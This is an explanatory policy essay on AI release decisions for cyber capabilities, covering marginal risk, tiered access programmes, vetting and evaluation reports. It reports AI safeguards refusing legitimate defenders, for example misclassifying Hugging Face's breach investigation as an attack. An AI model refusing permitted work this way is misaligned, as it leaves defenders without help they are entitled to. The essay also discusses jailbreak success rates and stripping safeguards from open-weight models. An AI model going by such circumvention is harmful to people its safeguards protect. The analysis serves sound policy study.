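Crossing a threshold usually leads to safeguards rather than a permanent ban. With the safeguard in the example, each malicious user adds 0.36 intrusions a year, which is under the limit, so the release can go ahead. OpenAI, for example, delayed parts of the development and release of its Astra model, strengthened the protections, and then judged that they "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

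The weak point is the word "sufficiently", because outsiders can't tell from a refusal rate whether the remaining risk is below any particular limit. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model out of its safeguards), compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. These rates don't measure how much misuse the safeguards prevent. If attempts were independent, an attacker who tried 20 times against Astra would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI also uses separate classifiers and watches accounts for repeated abuse, so the true chance may be far lower.

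### Deciding by marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues would judge a model by the risk it adds beyond what existing tools make possible. This rule is attractive because restricting something attackers can easily get elsewhere burdens defenders and protects nobody. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, which summarises other outlets' reporting, some security researchers make this argument about OpenAI's restrictions, which they feel put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

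Estimates of the Misuse-Use Tradeoff should account for the fact that some blocked attackers will switch to another model. The safeguard in the example blocks 144 intrusions, with a loss equivalent to 10. If half of the blocked intrusions happen anyway, the safeguard prevents 72. It stops being worthwhile only if more than 93% of them happen anyway. Easy access to rival models weakens the case for a well-targeted safeguard but doesn't necessarily defeat it. A safeguard that blocked only 15 intrusions with the same loss would stop being worthwhile once a third of them happened anyway.

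The usual objection to judging a release by its marginal risk is the "boiling frog" problem, in which small increases in risk add up across successive models. Comparing each model with a fixed older baseline answers that objection. Another problem arises when several developers apply the rule at the same time. Suppose three companies have equally capable models, and any one of the models would be enough for the malicious users to add 180 intrusions. Each company can truthfully claim that its own release adds no risk if the other two release theirs. All three then release, and the country gets 180 more intrusions. Marginal risk is a reasonable rule for one developer that can't influence the others, but a regulator, or companies that can coordinate, should calculate the marginal risk of all the releases together.

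### Deciding separately for each kind of user

If a capability has opposite effects on two groups, the ideal is to give it only to the group in which its effect is beneficial. Perfect separation would prevent all 200 intrusions in the example and add none. OpenAI and Anthropic tried to get close to this separation in 2026.

OpenAI began with identity checks in February. Its *Trusted Access for Cyber* promised defenders fewer obstacles but still prohibited data theft, creating malware and unauthorised testing. OpenAI later added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with extra cyber capabilities, for its most thoroughly vetted customers. In August it reorganised access into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Anthropic introduced three tiers in October. The table combines the current rules from OpenAI and from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

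| Access | Who qualifies | Main permitted work |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, standard | ordinary users | secure code review, threat modelling, patching |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | approved individuals and organisations | malware analysis, incident response, checking flaws and patches |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | approved organisations | advanced security assessments, controlled research on flaws |
| Anthropic, standard | ordinary users | code review, patching known flaws, sorting security alerts |
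| Anthropic, Defense Access | verified individuals and organisations on paid plans | malware analysis, incident response, confirming flaws |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | organisations, up to 75 users | authorised break-in tests, writing attack code |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | organisations, up to 25 users | authorised attacks on systems such as power grids |

Applicants for Anthropic's Defense Access must verify their identity, describe their work and meet basic security requirements. For Red Team Access, organisations must also attest that they carry out background checks, and testing firms need evidence such as an accreditation or public credit for finding a flaw. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access. Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data in every tier.

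The tiers differ greatly in what the models refuse. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or combining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with standard access and 2.0% with Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Red, completed 95.0%. Blue had little effect because it removed the separate filters around the model, but the model itself still refused. The test didn't cover the more routine defensive work that Blue is meant to help with. OpenAI has since become stricter with its strongest general models, and by the end of November, GPT-6.2 Astra kept its standard safeguards in Blue.

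Access to Astra's full cyber capabilities was even narrower at first, limited to a small group of testers that included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI declined to name the organisations.

Anthropic also separates users by what they receive. Its public model Fable 5 blocks some risky requests about cybersecurity and biology and passes them to an older model, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes tools in which the more capable Mythos 5 works in the background. The customer gets a suggested patch or a security alert and can't ask the model to write an attack. This approach is promising because it depends less on guessing the user's intentions. It isn't completely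 safe, since a list of flaws would help an attacker who submitted somebody else's code.

#### Evidence of effect

There is some evidence that vetted defenders benefit. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that Poland's national cyber response team used its models to help find six flaws in MikroTik's router software. MikroTik repaired them, and the team confirmed that the repairs stopped attacks it had already observed. A separate European review used models from OpenAI and others on 27 software projects, and maintainers confirmed 95% of the 88 possible flaws they assessed.

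OpenAI's own researchers have found many more. The Vanguard USA reports that a search of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, cost $1.2 million and produced patches for 948 possible flaws, or about $1,300 each. A company can do this work without giving outsiders access, so the result supports using the capability for defence more than any particular access policy.

None of these results shows how much misuse the restrictions prevented, or how much defenders would have achieved with the public models. Completion rates measure refusals, and a refused attacker may find help elsewhere. Anthropic had more applications for Red Team Access than it could review within its two-week target, so it could learn more from a staggered roll-out, reviewing equally suitable applicants in random order.

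### Unknown intentions, refused defenders and released weights

A user's purpose is rarely clear from the request. Anderljung and Hazell give the example of a request for the most effective ways to hack a network, which could come from a criminal or from the network's own security team. Access programmes therefore check identity, employment and permission to test a system, which are easier to verify than intent. These checks can still fail if an employee turns criminal or somebody steals an account, so both companies also require stronger login security.

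Imperfect vetting can still reduce intrusions, but admitting a few too many malicious users can outweigh the benefit. In the invented country, one malicious user causes as many intrusions as 90 defenders prevent. If vetting admits 9,000 defenders and 20 malicious users, the country has 144 fewer intrusions than under a ban. If a slow and careless process admits 2,000 defenders and 25 malicious users, the country has 5 more intrusions than under a ban, even though the process keeps out three-quarters of the malicious users.

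Safeguards also obstruct the people they are supposed to protect. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates from the leading models, and Anthropic warns even approved users to expect some mistaken blocks. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, had this problem when it investigated a break-in to its servers by OpenAI's agents. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the safeguards on Anthropic's models misclassified the investigation as an attack, so the company turned to open-weight models.

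Some defenders will never qualify for access. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists reasons for turning an organisation away, including doubts about its identity, the legal environment where it operates and the risk that it will pass the capability on. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, whereas OpenAI supplies models to NATO's communications agency. Private companies are making most of these judgements, which involve politics as well as security.

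A small business with no security staff has little use for an access programme, even if it qualifies. If well-defended organisations become harder to attack, criminals may target those left out. Subsidies can reduce this problem. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* commits $1 billion to cheaper access, training and support for essential services, and Anthropic has offered $35 million in credits for securing open-source software.

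Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot give different groups of users different access, because anyone can run the model and remove its safeguards. In July, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models. They acknowledged the risks but argued that defenders need capabilities comparable to attackers', and Hugging Face's experience supports that argument.

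A developer also can't take published weights back. Suppose the number of malicious users is equally likely to be 100 or 120, and nobody will know which until a year after release. With 100, the capability prevents a net 20 intrusions a year, and with 120 it adds a net 16. Over five years, published weights would prevent 100 intrusions or add 80, an average of 10 prevented. A developer that hosts the model itself can withdraw it after a bad first year, so its release would prevent 100 or add 16, an average of 42 prevented. Being able to withdraw the model makes the release about four times as valuable, even though the expected effect in the first year is the same.

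### What an evaluation report should contain

Most of the disagreement between the four positions is about values or about what other people will do, so an evaluation can't settle it. But a single report could give all four sides the figures they need.

| Decision rule | What the report should give |
|---|---|
| Net effect | effects on beneficial and harmful users in the same unit, for each release option |
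| Threshold | the limit chosen before testing, whom or what it covers, and results with and without safeguards |
| Marginal risk | comparisons with the best tools already available and with a fixed older baseline |
| Separate decisions by user | the effect for each kind of user, and the share of each kind that the safeguards block |

Every estimate needs a range. If the limit is one added intrusion per malicious user, an estimate of 0.36 is not reassuring when the data are also compatible with 1.5. The report should also state who took part, which version of the model they used and how much training they had, because readers facing a different decision may need to adjust the result.

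Current reports fall well short of this. Amazon's researchers cite a review that found no model report met all the chemical and biological evaluation criteria in STREAM, a reporting standard. Reports on cyber safeguards tend to give refusal rates for dangerous requests but much less information about harmless ones, even though a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the dangerous requests.

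Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that counts both refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones, and tests whether common tricks can get around the refusals. Measuring both is a clear improvement, but a combined score can hide the difference between a model that refuses to help defenders and one that helps attackers. Developers should publish the two rates separately for each access tier.

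Some details should stay private. Anderljung and Hazell point out that detection works better when the people it targets don't know how it works, and a full account of a successful weapons plan would be dangerous in itself. A developer can give these details to a government institute or another trusted reviewer and still publish the sample sizes, effects and error rates.
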